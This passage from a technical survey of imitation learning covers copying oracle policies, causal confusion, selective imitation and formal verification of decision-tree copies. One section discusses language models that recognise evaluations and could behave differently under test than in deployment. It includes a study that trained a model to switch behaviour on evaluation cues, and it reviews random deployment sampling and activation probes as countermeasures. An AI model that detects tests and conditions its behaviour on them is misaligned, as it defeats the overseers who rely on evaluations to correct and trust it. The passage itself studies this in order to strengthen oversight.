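The unrestricted oracle succeeded every time. The cloned learner scored 24% in Corners, about what it would score by heading for one corner at random. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the same information as the oracle, all the older methods matched or approached the oracle's performance. This control shows whether a learner falls short because it lacks information or because its policy class is too small, and developers could use it whenever a learner stops improving.

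Reinforcement learning without an oracle solved the first two tasks as well as RAIL did, so the oracle at most shortened training there. RAIL did better in CollectHealth. Mammadov and colleagues do not prove that the encoders remove all private information, but in Corners a separate network guessed the target correctly from the oracle's encoded starting state only 25.4% of the time, against 25% by chance.

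Li and colleagues let the oracle see everything but keep it close to the learner's policy. In each round, the oracle improves through reinforcement learning, the learner copies it, and the oracle then returns to the learner's policy. Suppose that in the two-door problem the reward is 2 when the left door is correct and 1 when the right door is, and that the oracle and learner both start by opening each door half the time. One round might raise the oracle's chance of opening the left door to 60% where that door is correct, and lower it to 45% where it isn't, because the larger reward has a stronger effect. The learner copies the average, 52.5%, and the oracle restarts from there. After many rounds both always open the left door, which is the best the learner can do. Li and colleagues prove that, when the oracle uses a standard kind of update and the other steps are exact, the learner improves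 as it would under direct reinforcement learning. Instead of resetting the oracle fully, their practical version penalizes it for moving too far from the learner's policy.

Song and colleagues tried a milder change by training the oracle with more motor noise than the task contains. An oracle that can't rely on precise movements tends to react less to small differences between states, and the learner may be unable to see those differences. When the task's noise level was 0.2, the best-performing learners had oracles trained with more noise than that. The improvement was large for the humanoid and small for the dog, and it disappeared in tasks without noise.

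For language models, Zhang limits the oracle to the first half of the reference solution and adds only part of the influence of the second half:

$$\log q_\lambda = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}) - C$$

C makes the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 0 the oracle receives half the solution, and with λ = 1 it receives all of it. On tests of mathematics, code, science and medicine, this method scored 2.3 points higher on average than training with the full solution, and reduced the number of shortcuts based on hidden information by 21.7%.

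Hossain and colleagues instead restrict where the oracle gives advice. They train only on attempts that reached the correct answer, where the reference solution makes little difference, and show the oracle another of the learner's own attempts in place of that solution. On three mathematics competitions, this raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 3.2 points, compared with 0.1 for ordinary self-distillation. But the ordinary method nearly caught up when it had more problems to train on, finishing 1 point behind for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.1 behind for the 4-billion-parameter one. Most of these scores come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

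### Faithful to a weaker oracle

Restricting the oracle makes high agreement possible, but it also changes what the agreement is with. Write $\pi^*$ for the unrestricted oracle and $\pi^r$ for the restricted one. The learner's total loss is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^r)\big] + \big[J(\pi^r) - J(\pi)\big]$$

Agreement with the restricted oracle limits only the second bracket. In the two-door problem, the restricted oracle looks first and earns 0.9, so the first bracket is 0.1. A learner that copies it perfectly has 100% whole-path agreement but still earns 0.1 less than the unrestricted oracle. If looking reduced the reward by 3 instead of 0.1, the restricted oracle and its copy would both earn −2, and their agreement would still be 100%.

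The first bracket can be large. Mammadov and colleagues also tested QuarterCheetah, a simulated robot whose learner sees partly masked images. The unrestricted oracle scored 2,187. When they penalised it for actions the learner couldn't match, its score fell to 963 and the learner reached 721. RAIL's oracle scored 2,628, more than the unrestricted one, so RAIL's observation encoding probably helped training more than the restriction hurt it.

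The loss may also not show up in success rates. In Corners, the controller starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid, four moves from any corner. A learner that visits the corners in order needs 16 moves on average to find the target, while the unrestricted oracle needs four. Both succeed every time because a run may last 60 moves.

Guarantees for the unrestricted oracle don't carry over to the restricted one either. If developers have proved that the unrestricted oracle never opens the dangerous door, they need a new proof for the restricted oracle, which has to look to get its information. If the unrestricted oracle is the controller that will be deployed, developers can learn little about it from a copy of the restricted one.

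### When the oracle has more time to think

An oracle can have an advantage over the learner even when both see the same thing. Suppose a sign beside the doors shows a chess position, and the left door is safe if White can force a win. White can force a win in half of the positions. The oracle searches through possible moves for a minute, while the learner has to choose at a glance.

What the learner observes now fully determines the hidden variable, so the mutual information in the averaging result is zero. Some policy based on the sign alone would match the oracle perfectly. But a small network may be unable to represent that policy, or training may fail to find it. If the learner can't tell the positions apart, it averages over them and earns −4.5, as it did when the information was hidden.

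A learner that is usually right can still do poorly. If it picks the safe door with probability p, its average payoff is 11p − 10. At p = 95%, it earns 0.45, half as much as a controller that looks behind the doors first and so never matches the oracle's first action. The learner earns more than that controller only when p is above about 99.1%.

Recordings can help developers tell whether a gap comes from hidden information or from the oracle's extra computation. With hidden information, the same observation can appear with two different actions, as in Pong. This can't happen if the oracle is deterministic and only has more time. In that case, a larger network, more examples or more time to work through the problem may close the gap, but none of these would reveal a hidden coin toss. In practice, two sensor readings are rarely identical, so developers may need the control that Mammadov and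 colleagues used, which is to give the learner everything the oracle sees. Any gap that remains comes from computation, the policy class or the training.

A reference solution to a mathematics problem is closer to the second case, because the problem determines its correct answer. Hossain and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable learner could work out what the reference contains. Their experiment therefore partly measures what a model loses when it has to do that work itself. With the larger Qwen3-4B, the advantage from seeing the solution on failed attempts shrank from 40 percentage points to 17. The learner's recovery rate rose from 37% to 50%, but the informed oracle's fell from 77% to 67%, so the narrowing isn't all due to a more capable learner. Each model continued its own failed attempts, and the larger model's may have come from harder problems.

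Controllers that plan ahead can be much easier to copy. The networks that copied the slow planners for the chemical reactor and the impact wrench stayed close to their oracles in nearly all test runs. One likely reason is that the best coolant flow or motor torque usually changes gradually with the state, so a network can estimate it from nearby examples, whereas in chess moving a single pawn can turn a win into a loss.

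When a learner copies a slow planner, its agreement with the full oracle measures only what it loses by answering quickly. Developers could also stop the oracle's search after the few milliseconds the learner is allowed and compare the outcomes of the two. If the shortened search does better, the learner has no speed advantage to make up for its errors.

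## Agreement in tests and different behaviour elsewhere

A learner that can observe and represent everything the oracle uses may still base its actions on something else. It can then match the oracle throughout a test but stop matching it when conditions change or the test ends.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a person. The first is trained on images showing the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. On the road, it never starts to brake because the light stays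 off until it does. The second network has to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

In *causal confusion*, the learner treats a by-product of the oracle's action as its cause, and extra information makes this error worse.

Suppose the cart has a lamp that shows the action from the previous step. In every 100-step run, the oracle accelerates for 40 steps, coasts for 40 and brakes for 20. In recordings of the oracle, a learner that starts by accelerating and then repeats whatever the lamp shows matches it on 98% of steps. The learner is wrong only at steps 41 and 81, where the oracle changes its action. When the learner controls the cart, it accelerates for all 100 steps.

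Whole-path agreement is zero, so it would have exposed this learner's fault. The NPL is 40 on either controller's runs. The lamp is part of the state and responds to both controllers in the same way, so the proof by Abdelzad and colleagues applies. Per-step agreement on recordings hides the fault because the action rarely changes, and only the steps where it changes show whether the learner changes action at the right time.

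De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on MountainCar, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and on three Atari games. They gave one learner the oracle's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number in the corner of the screen. A second learner had the same network design and recordings but not this input. Both reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. When the learners had to act for themselves, the one with the extra input either needed many more recordings to do as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong, it earned less reward even though it had the lower error on held-out recordings.

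They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
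| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with the better score on recordings drove about half as far and needed more interventions. The collision counts vary too much to be convincing on their own. The comparison shows that the position history made driving worse. De Haan and colleagues attributed this to causal confusion, though Wang and colleagues did not. De Haan and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence for this explanation, because the only extra input was the previous action, whereas a position history also contains information useful for driving.

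### Finding out which inputs matter

Recordings alone may not show which inputs the oracle uses. In MountainCar, the oracle uses the car's position and speed. De Haan and colleagues measured how much each input reveals about the oracle's action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which is irrelevant, carried 0.654. A standard remedy is to measure what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three values then fell below 0.03 bits, and the irrelevant input had the highest. The method fails because the previous state and action already determine the current position and speed, so these seem to add nothing.

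De Haan and colleagues therefore collected new evidence:

1. Train one network to act on any subset of the inputs, by hiding a random subset in each training example and telling the network which ones are hidden. With n inputs, this produces $2^n$ policies.
2. Let some of these policies control the system, and record either the total reward of each run or the oracle's actions at states where the policies disagree most.
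3. Estimate from the results how much each input helps, and keep the subset that does best.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the learner could identify the correct inputs using either rewards or oracle queries. With rewards, it needed only tens of runs to perform nearly as well as a learner that had never seen the misleading input. With oracle queries, it did better than DAgger given the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

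In the Atari games, rewards helped but oracle queries did not. De Haan and colleagues suggest this was because agreement with the oracle is an imperfect substitute for reward. The method also needs inputs that separate the causes from everything else. Mixing the three MountainCar inputs with a fixed rotation lowered the average score after oracle queries from −140 to −165.

Later research has focused on learners that repeat past actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the most frequent form of causal confusion, and trains the learner against an adversary that tries to predict the misleading signal. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports better results than earlier solutions. The problem was still common enough in driving that *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based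 Planner* (2025) introduced a new simulator and benchmark for it. One remedy it describes hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so the network has to use other cues.

### When the world changes

The lamp misleads the learner because the learner's own actions change what the lamp shows. Cues that don't depend on the learner can also mislead it. Suppose a flashing beacon stands beside every obstacle on the test track, and the oracle brakes for obstacles while the learner brakes for beacons. Their whole-path agreement is 100%, no matter which controller drives or how many runs are made. On a second track without beacons, the learner hits every obstacle.

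A test result can partly carry over to new conditions if the change is mild enough. If no run becomes more than w times as likely as before, the share of runs with a disagreement can grow at most w-fold. For example, if obstacles become 100 times as common, appearing in 1 run in 10, the original cart learner's disagreement rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. But no finite w covers runs that were impossible on the old track, such as one with an obstacle but no beacon. The recordings don't include the oracle's actions in those states, so agreement on the recordings can't determine what the oracle would do there, even with unlimited data.

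### Acting until the candidates disagree

A learner in this position could act where the recordings settle what the oracle would do, and stop where they don't. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang develop this idea as *selective imitation*. Developers need two sets of oracle runs: m runs from the old environment with the oracle's actions, and n runs from the new one that show only the states. For deterministic policies, the method works as follows:

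1. Keep every policy in the class that matches all the recorded actions, and pick any one of them as the *base policy*.
2. Choose a small set of the other matching policies as *validators*, using the recordings from the new environment.
3. Let the base policy act for as long as every validator would choose the same action.
4. Stop before acting at the first state where any validator disagrees.

In the earlier example of a cart whose policies respond only to speed and obstacles, nine of the 81 possible policies fitted recordings without obstacles. Suppose the base policy is the one that ignores obstacles. Four of the nine differ from it at every obstacle, whether the cart is slow or fast, and any of these four used as a validator would stop the cart each time. The developers don't need to know which of the nine is the oracle, because the disagreement shows that the recordings don't determine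 what the oracle would do at an obstacle.

The method has two guarantees. *Completeness* means that the learner rarely stops in the old environment. *Soundness* means that in the new environment the learner's expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the oracle's would be under the same stopping rule. If the class contains the oracle, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{stopping rate} \le \frac{2Z}{m}, \qquad \text{extra cost} \le C_{\max}\left(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}} + \frac{3Z}{n}\right)$$

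$$Z = \big(\lceil \log_2(5/\delta)\rceil \lceil 2/\eta\rceil + 1\big)\ln|\Pi| + \ln(5/\delta)$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a run and η is a tolerance that the developers choose. (The full formula has another term for imperfect computation, which they can make as small as they like.) With 1,000 policies, η = 10% and δ = 1%, the method uses up to 180 validators. Given 100,000 runs of each kind, it stops in at most 2.5% of runs in the old environment, and its extra cost in the new one is at most 19% of the maximum. With the best choice of η, both limits shrink roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving them takes about four times as much data.

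These figures are weak for so much data because the environment is allowed to change in any way. Under unchanged conditions, 1,000 recordings and the same number of policies limited disagreement to 1.15%. At least the horizon matters only through the resources each run takes and the size of the class. Goel and colleagues show that a simpler method, which decides separately at each step whether to stop, would need a number of runs that grows with the square of the horizon.

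### Why a few validators are enough

The class might contain millions of policies that match the recordings, and any of them could be the oracle. Using all of them as validators would be sound, but the learner might stop almost immediately. Goel and colleagues prove that about 1/ρ validators are enough to keep the risk of stopping too late at ρ on the recorded runs.

On each run, every matching policy has a first step at which it disagrees with the base policy. The learner stops too late if the oracle's first disagreement comes before that of every validator. Suppose a challenger who wants this to happen picks the oracle at random from a known distribution, and a defender draws K validators from the same distribution. At most one of these K + 1 policies can disagree strictly before all the others, and each is equally likely to be that one. The challenger therefore succeeds with probability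 at most 1/(K + 1), which is below 5% with 20 validators.

The defender can therefore keep the risk below 5% against any probabilities known in advance. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that a single random way of choosing validators works against every matching policy. The oracle is one of those policies, so the method works against it even if nobody knows which one it is. The argument doesn't depend on the number of states, the horizon or the number of policies.

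A single draw may still produce a set with a high risk of a late stop. This risk averages at most ρ over draws, so at least half of the draws give a set with a risk of at most 2ρ. The algorithm draws several sets and combines them. With nine sets, the chance that all of them have a risk above 2ρ is at most 1 in 512.

### What the method needs and leaves open

The recordings from the new environment must show the oracle in control. Until the base policy first disagrees with the oracle, both visit the same states, so these recordings show the states the learner needs to handle. Goel and colleagues suggest dashcam footage, since it shows where human drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. For many learners, such recordings cannot exist. For example, the oracle for Lee and colleagues' walking robot runs only in a simulator, so nobody can record it on a real mountain.

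A learner that always stops would also satisfy the soundness guarantee. Goel and colleagues can limit how often the learner stops in the new environment only if the change of environment is limited, and they must still add a penalty because the learner's own actions can lead it away from familiar states. The basic guarantee also ignores any cost after the learner stops, which is reasonable for a cart that can safely stand still but not for a car in the middle lane. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the oracle takes over and the cost counts until the end of the run.

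If the class doesn't contain the oracle, stopping may fail altogether. In the smaller class of cart policies that all ignore obstacles, only one policy fits the recordings, so no validator can disagree with it and it drives into every obstacle. For such classes, Goel and colleagues use the policy with the fewest mismatched runs as the base policy and let validators contradict some recordings at a penalty. The limits on the stopping rate and the extra cost grow with the square root of Δ, the smallest disagreement rate with the oracle that any policy in the class can achieve in both environments. Even with unlimited data, both limits are about 21% if Δ is 1%, and reducing them to 2% requires a Δ of about 0.01%. The limits hold only on average over the random choice of validators, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to compute that choice.

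The only experiment used LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The old environment had no wind, while the new one had wind and a stronger push at the start. In each of 20 trials, the learner had 30 recorded runs from each environment and handed control to the oracle when it stopped. With a suitable threshold, it rarely handed over control when there was no wind, but did so often enough in wind to perform better. However, this learner chose its actions probabilistically, so the method added up small differences in action probabilities instead of waiting for a single disagreement. Goel and colleagues also chose the three validators by a quicker method that the theorem doesn't cover. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the idea than for the guarantee.

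### Policies that act alike under test

Selective imitation assumes that the developers know which environment is new. But the test itself may be the unusual environment, and the learner may respond to features that distinguish the test from deployment. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines whether a language model's good behaviour in a finite set of tests can identify how it will behave everywhere.

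Let h be the history of a conversation or run, and z any signal that is more common in tests than in deployment, such as a standard opening message. A policy chooses actions with probability π(a | h, z). The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The test covers only a limited set of histories.
- The policy class includes policies that respond to z.
- Two policies in the class behave identically on all the histories and signals that occur in the test, but differ on others.

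The conclusion is that no test of this kind can tell these two policies apart. The probability of any history under test is

$$P(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{test}) \prod_i P(o_i \mid h_{i-1})\,\pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, o_i, z)$$

where $o_i$ is what the tester shows the model at step i. Exchanging one policy for the other changes none of the factors, so both produce the same test data with the same probability. Repeating the test a million times would not help.

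The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The nine cart policies already satisfy it without any signal, because they agree whenever the track is clear. The signal matters because it allows disagreement to be common in deployment. When conditions don't change, a disagreement that a long test misses has to be rare, but a policy that responds to the test can disagree in half of all deployed runs and never in the test.

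Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the test but appear only half the time in deployment. One policy avoids lava everywhere, and the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. He ran each policy for 100,000 episodes per environment.

| Failure rate | Always avoids lava | Shortcut without guardrails |
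|---|---|---|
| In the test | 0.009% | 0.008% |
| In deployment | 0.024% | 48.381% |

If the first policy were the oracle and the second its learner, a certificate from the test would correctly report their agreement under test but give no information about deployment. The second policy need not be trying to pass tests. Santos-Grueiro also describes a policy that relies on the guardrails to find its way, like a cart that brakes for beacons. His theorem covers both kinds because tests can't distinguish them.

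One objection is that training favours simple policies and would rarely produce one with a separate mode for tests. In response, Santos-Grueiro trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on about 1,500 examples to give one harmless label when a message announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model gave the correct label on every new prompt, but in only 15.9% of cases when he rephrased the messages. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a policy when the examples reward it, but the experiment doesn't show that it would do so without them.

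### Checking deployment at random

Developers could avoid the problem by drawing their test from deployment itself. They would pick a random sample of deployed runs without announcing which ones, and compare the learner's actions with the oracle's. Santos-Grueiro doesn't discuss this option, but his paper contains a bound that supports it. Let I be the information, in natural-logarithm units, that the learner's observations carry about whether it is being tested. If tests and deployment are equally common, the total variation distance between its actions in the two settings is at most

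$$\sqrt{2I}$$

When I is zero, the distance is zero, but the bound weakens quickly as I increases. If I is 0.005, less than 1% of the information a learner would have if it always knew, the distance can be as large as 10%.

Random sampling can bring I to exactly zero. The safest way is to record every run and choose which ones to check only after the learner has acted, so that nothing it observed could depend on the choice. The checked runs are then an ordinary random sample of deployment, and if 459 of them show no disagreement, whole-path agreement is at least 99%, with 99% confidence, as before. In the lava example, 100,000 test runs showed nothing unusual, but ten randomly chosen deployment runs would have about a 99.9% chance of including a failure.

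Random sampling answers the argument as far as rates are concerned, because it restores the certificate's bound on how often the learner disagrees with the oracle. The theorem still holds, since two policies that differ only in very rare situations remain indistinguishable, but a certificate was never meant to identify the exact policy.

The guarantee covers only the period that the developers sampled. A learner might respond to the date, or to an event that hasn't happened yet, and change its behaviour in every run at once. Runs from January to June contain no evidence about a change in July. The developers would discover the change if they kept sampling, but only after a delay. If they check 1% of runs and the learner begins to disagree with the oracle in all of them, they will find the first disagreement after about 100 runs on average. The same problem arises if many copies of a learner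 influence one another, because their runs are then not independent.

Developers also find the disagreements in such a sample only after the policy has acted. That may be acceptable for a text assistant, but for the cart it means a real collision. Developers could limit the damage by starting with few runs or low speeds, but the sample would then cover only those conditions. The method also requires the oracle's action in every checked state, which an oracle can't provide if it depends on information available only in a simulator.

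Before releasing a language model, developers have no deployment conversations to sample. They can approximate them by taking real conversations with an older model, removing the last answers and having the new model write replacements. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that conversations prepared in this way still carried traces of the model that wrote the original. Each model rewrote the ends of conversations from six models and then judged how test-like its own versions appeared. The identity of the original model explained 8.4–11.3% of the variation in these judgements, and replacing more of the recent messages didn't consistently reduce this share. Such conversations are probably closer to deployment than an invented test, but they don't bring I to zero.

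### How well language models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* measures this ability directly. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from public records of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

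The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that, with a suitable cut-off, a model flags evaluations at least 53 percentage points more often than real use. If a policy acted on that judgement, its rate of disagreement with an oracle could differ by at least as much between tests and deployment. This difference is hypothetical, and no model in the study was found to behave that way.

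Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked afterwards, with the whole transcript available. They did not measure whether models consider the question without being asked, or act on the answer. They also assume that the models answered honestly. Their examples of real use came from public sources and may differ from a company's actual traffic. Every model judged conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so the choice of examples can change the ranking of the models.

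Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six models under evaluation, and more than 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. Yet a linear classifier could tell evaluations from real use based on the models' internal activity, whatever their size or design. Mentions have been much more common in other tests. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the share of answers that mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. A low rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise a test.

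*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) draws the same conclusion as Santos-Grueiro, that behaviour alone can't rule out conditional policies if models can recognise when they are being tested. The measurements support the premise that current language models can do this, but they don't show how many of these models follow a conditional policy.

### Evidence other than actions

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, so a tester can check whether the reasons fit the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that drive from camera images. They call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action, which is a separate question from whether the model is a faithful copy of an oracle. Their checks compare the scene with the description, the description with the justification,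 and the justification with the manoeuvre. They prove that faithful reasoning would pass every check if the checks were perfect. Unfaithful reasoning could pass too, because a model can write a consistent explanation and compute its action in some other way.

In one comparison, an annotator judged 200 driving scenes before and after a model's reinforcement learning. The predicted paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so the two were only loosely connected. A more informative test changes the scene. If a model's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, the tester can remove the tree from the image and check whether the car now stays in its lane. Foutter and colleagues trained a model to give more consistent reasons, and it responded to such edited scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. Editing scenes provides the same kind of evidence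 that de Haan and colleagues obtained by hiding inputs. It shows what the action depends on, but only for the features that testers chose to change.

Internal activity could in principle distinguish two policies whose actions match throughout a test. Santos-Grueiro proposes recording it along with the actions, since a policy that first detects whether it is under test must perform a computation that the other doesn't need. If a classifier can detect from the activity whether the model is under test, the model contains that information, but the information may not affect its actions. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the activity and observing the behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing a model's internal signal for evaluations changed how safely it behaved, which shows that the signal affects actions in those models. But if a tester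 removes the signal and nothing changes, the model may hold the same information in another form. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can give a reliable guarantee.

Developers can get much stronger evidence for small controllers. If they disconnect the cart's lamp or cover the dashboard, they know without a test that the learner can't respond to it. They can also show that a decision tree ignores a signal by listing the inputs the tree uses. Neither method works for a language model, because the signs of a test can be spread across the whole text it has to read to do its job.

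## Formal proof about a copy and about its distance from the oracle

A solver can prove much more about a decision tree than which inputs it ignores. Each path through a tree is a short list of comparisons, so the solver can reason about all the paths together and either prove that no run breaks a rule or produce a run that does. Answering the same question about a neural network can take too long, which is why developers copy opaque oracles into trees. A proof about the tree extends to the oracle only if developers can also bound how far the two controllers differ.

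### How VIPER chooses what to copy

VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, collects data in rounds as DAgger does, but changes how it trains each tree. It draws a training set from all the data collected so far, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight, and fits the tree with a standard algorithm called CART. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = Q(s, \pi^*(s)) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

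The weight of a state s is the reward lost if the learner takes the worst available action in s and the oracle makes every later choice. Suppose the worst action loses 10,000 units of reward when the cart faces an obstacle and 1 unit at any other step. If the cart faces an obstacle in one of every 100,000 recorded steps, those steps make up about 9% of the weighted training set.

The weights depend on the worst action, which may not be the one the learner would choose. This matters in a small decision problem that Bastani and colleagues use to show that counting mismatches can mislead. The oracle walks left along a corridor, then takes one step down to collect a prize. One candidate always walks left, so it differs from the oracle only at the final turn but gets nothing. The other always walks right, disagrees at every step and reaches a prize almost as large. Scoring each candidate by how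 much reward its own actions lose favours the second. But stepping down anywhere else in the corridor ends the run with nothing, so the worst action loses the whole prize at every state. All the states therefore have the same weight, and a weighted count still favours the first candidate. VIPER uses these weights despite this inaccuracy because they don't depend on the learner's action, which allows it to use an ordinary tree-building algorithm.

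Some oracles give action probabilities but no values. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q, so a state gets a high weight if the oracle's chosen action is much more probable than its least likely one. This weight matches the loss from a mistake if the oracle is optimal in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. Otherwise, it measures the oracle's confidence.

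The guarantee has the form

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le H\varepsilon + \tilde{O}(1)$$

where ε is the smallest average weighted error that any single policy in the class could have achieved on the states visited during training, and the last term grows at most logarithmically. DAgger's bound multiplies an unweighted error by the recoverability constant μ, even if the learner makes no mistakes where they would be expensive. VIPER's bound is better in that case. However, the theorem requires a training method with properties that no known method for decision trees has, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore covers an idealised version of VIPER. It also limits lost reward, not disagreement, so a tree could satisfy it while often choosing different actions from the oracle.

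The experiments support the weighting more directly. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to earn a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than its oracle.

### What the solver proved, and what it found

Toy Pong has a ball that bounces around a screen and a paddle at the bottom that must not miss it. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's position and velocity, each in two directions, and the paddle's position. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. A solver can't check an endless game step by step, so they proved that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The same proof applies again after each return, so it covers a game of any length.

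Within each leaf of the tree, and between bounces, the next state is a linear function of the current one, so the 40 steps can be written as a formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The solver, Z3, looks for a starting state that makes the formula fail. If none exists, the tree is correct for every starting state in the region.

The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games, which rules out only a failure rate above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Z3 found a failure that had not occurred in those games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in this situation or by lengthening the paddle. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

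The other proofs cover less, as the table shows.

| Task | Tree | Result | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | Never loses, after either fix | under 5 seconds |
| CartPole, moving right | 3 nodes | Pole stays near upright for 10 steps, in a linear approximation | 1.5 seconds |
| CartPole, standing still | 3 nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf | Returns to upright from any state within 0.03 of it, in a polynomial approximation | 3.9 seconds |
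| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | At five states, the distance to the nearest state with a different action | under 2.9 seconds each |

The Atari result doesn't show that the tree plays well, because nobody had a formula for how the game responds to an action. In the first CartPole task, the test runs lasted 200 steps, but the proof covers 10. For the second, neither the original network nor its tree brought the pole back to rest, since a perfect score required only that it didn't fall. Bastani and colleagues had to replace the network with a controller from classical control theory and copy that instead.

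### A proof about the tree covers the tree

Z3 found a starting state from which the toy Pong tree loses. The network that the tree copied did not lose from that state, so the fault was in the copy. Bastani and colleagues add that they couldn't know whether the network failed from some other state. After repairing the tree, they had a proof that it never loses, but they still didn't know whether the network could lose.

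Abdelzad and colleagues criticised earlier work for overlooking this gap, and noted that some papers' titles suggest the networks themselves have been verified. In their comparison on CartPole, for example, the error of VIPER's trees peaked before step 20, and the proof by Bastani and colleagues covers the first 10 steps. The two papers used different oracles, so the tree that Z3 checked may not have made these early errors.

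Extending a proof about the tree to the oracle requires a limit on how often the two disagree. If the tree provably never loses, the first-disagreement bound implies that the oracle loses in at most the share of runs in which the two controllers disagree somewhere. If 459 random runs show complete agreement, that share is below 1% with 99% confidence, so the proof about the tree also provides a statistical certificate for the oracle.

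### Five drones and eighteen properties

Farooq and Iqbal tried to extend proofs about trees to networks in a larger system. A team of drones moves on a 20 × 20 grid to capture three targets within 200 steps. Each drone sees only its surroundings and can send one of 128 coded messages to nearby drones. The oracle is a set of trained neural networks, and the learner is a set of decision trees, one per drone, each with about 1,800 tests.

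Trees given the drones' raw observations matched the networks at 78.2% of steps. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 more informative inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, and agreement rose to 97.9%. They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. For the five-drone team, 16 of 18 required properties held, including all five safety properties. The calculated collision probability was 0.3% per episode, against a limit of 1%. The two properties that failed concerned performance. The drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%, and divided their roles less often than required.

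The model that PRISM analysed adds two further approximations to the trees. In the model, a drone follows its tree's choice with a probability estimated from test data, 94% on average, and otherwise takes a random action. Because a model of the whole team would be too large, PRISM examines two drones at a time and replaces the others with statistical summaries from 1,000 simulated episodes. The calculated probabilities would therefore be estimates, not strict limits, even if the trees themselves flew the drones.

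### Why 97.9% agreement does not carry the result over

To transfer a safety property to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal turn to the per-step bound, the horizon times the disagreement rate:

$$H e = 200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$$

No probability exceeds 1, so the bound does not rule out the networks colliding in every episode. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that it is vacuous here. The formula also treats the team as one controller. Five drones make up to 1,000 decisions per episode, so the expected number of mismatches can reach 21. If mismatches were independent, a single drone would match its tree at every step in only 1.4% of 200-step episodes.

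With the formula as written, the collision bound is below 1% only if the disagreement rate is below 0.0035%, which is 1/600 of the measured rate. Counting all five drones would lower that threshold by another factor of five.

The location of the mismatches suggests that most are harmless, but doesn't prove it. Only 7% occurred when another drone was within two squares, though that is still about 1.5 per full-length episode. Collisions are much rarer, so most of these mismatches can't have caused one.

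The evidence for transfer comes from simulating the networks themselves:

| Property | Model of the trees | Networks, simulated | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
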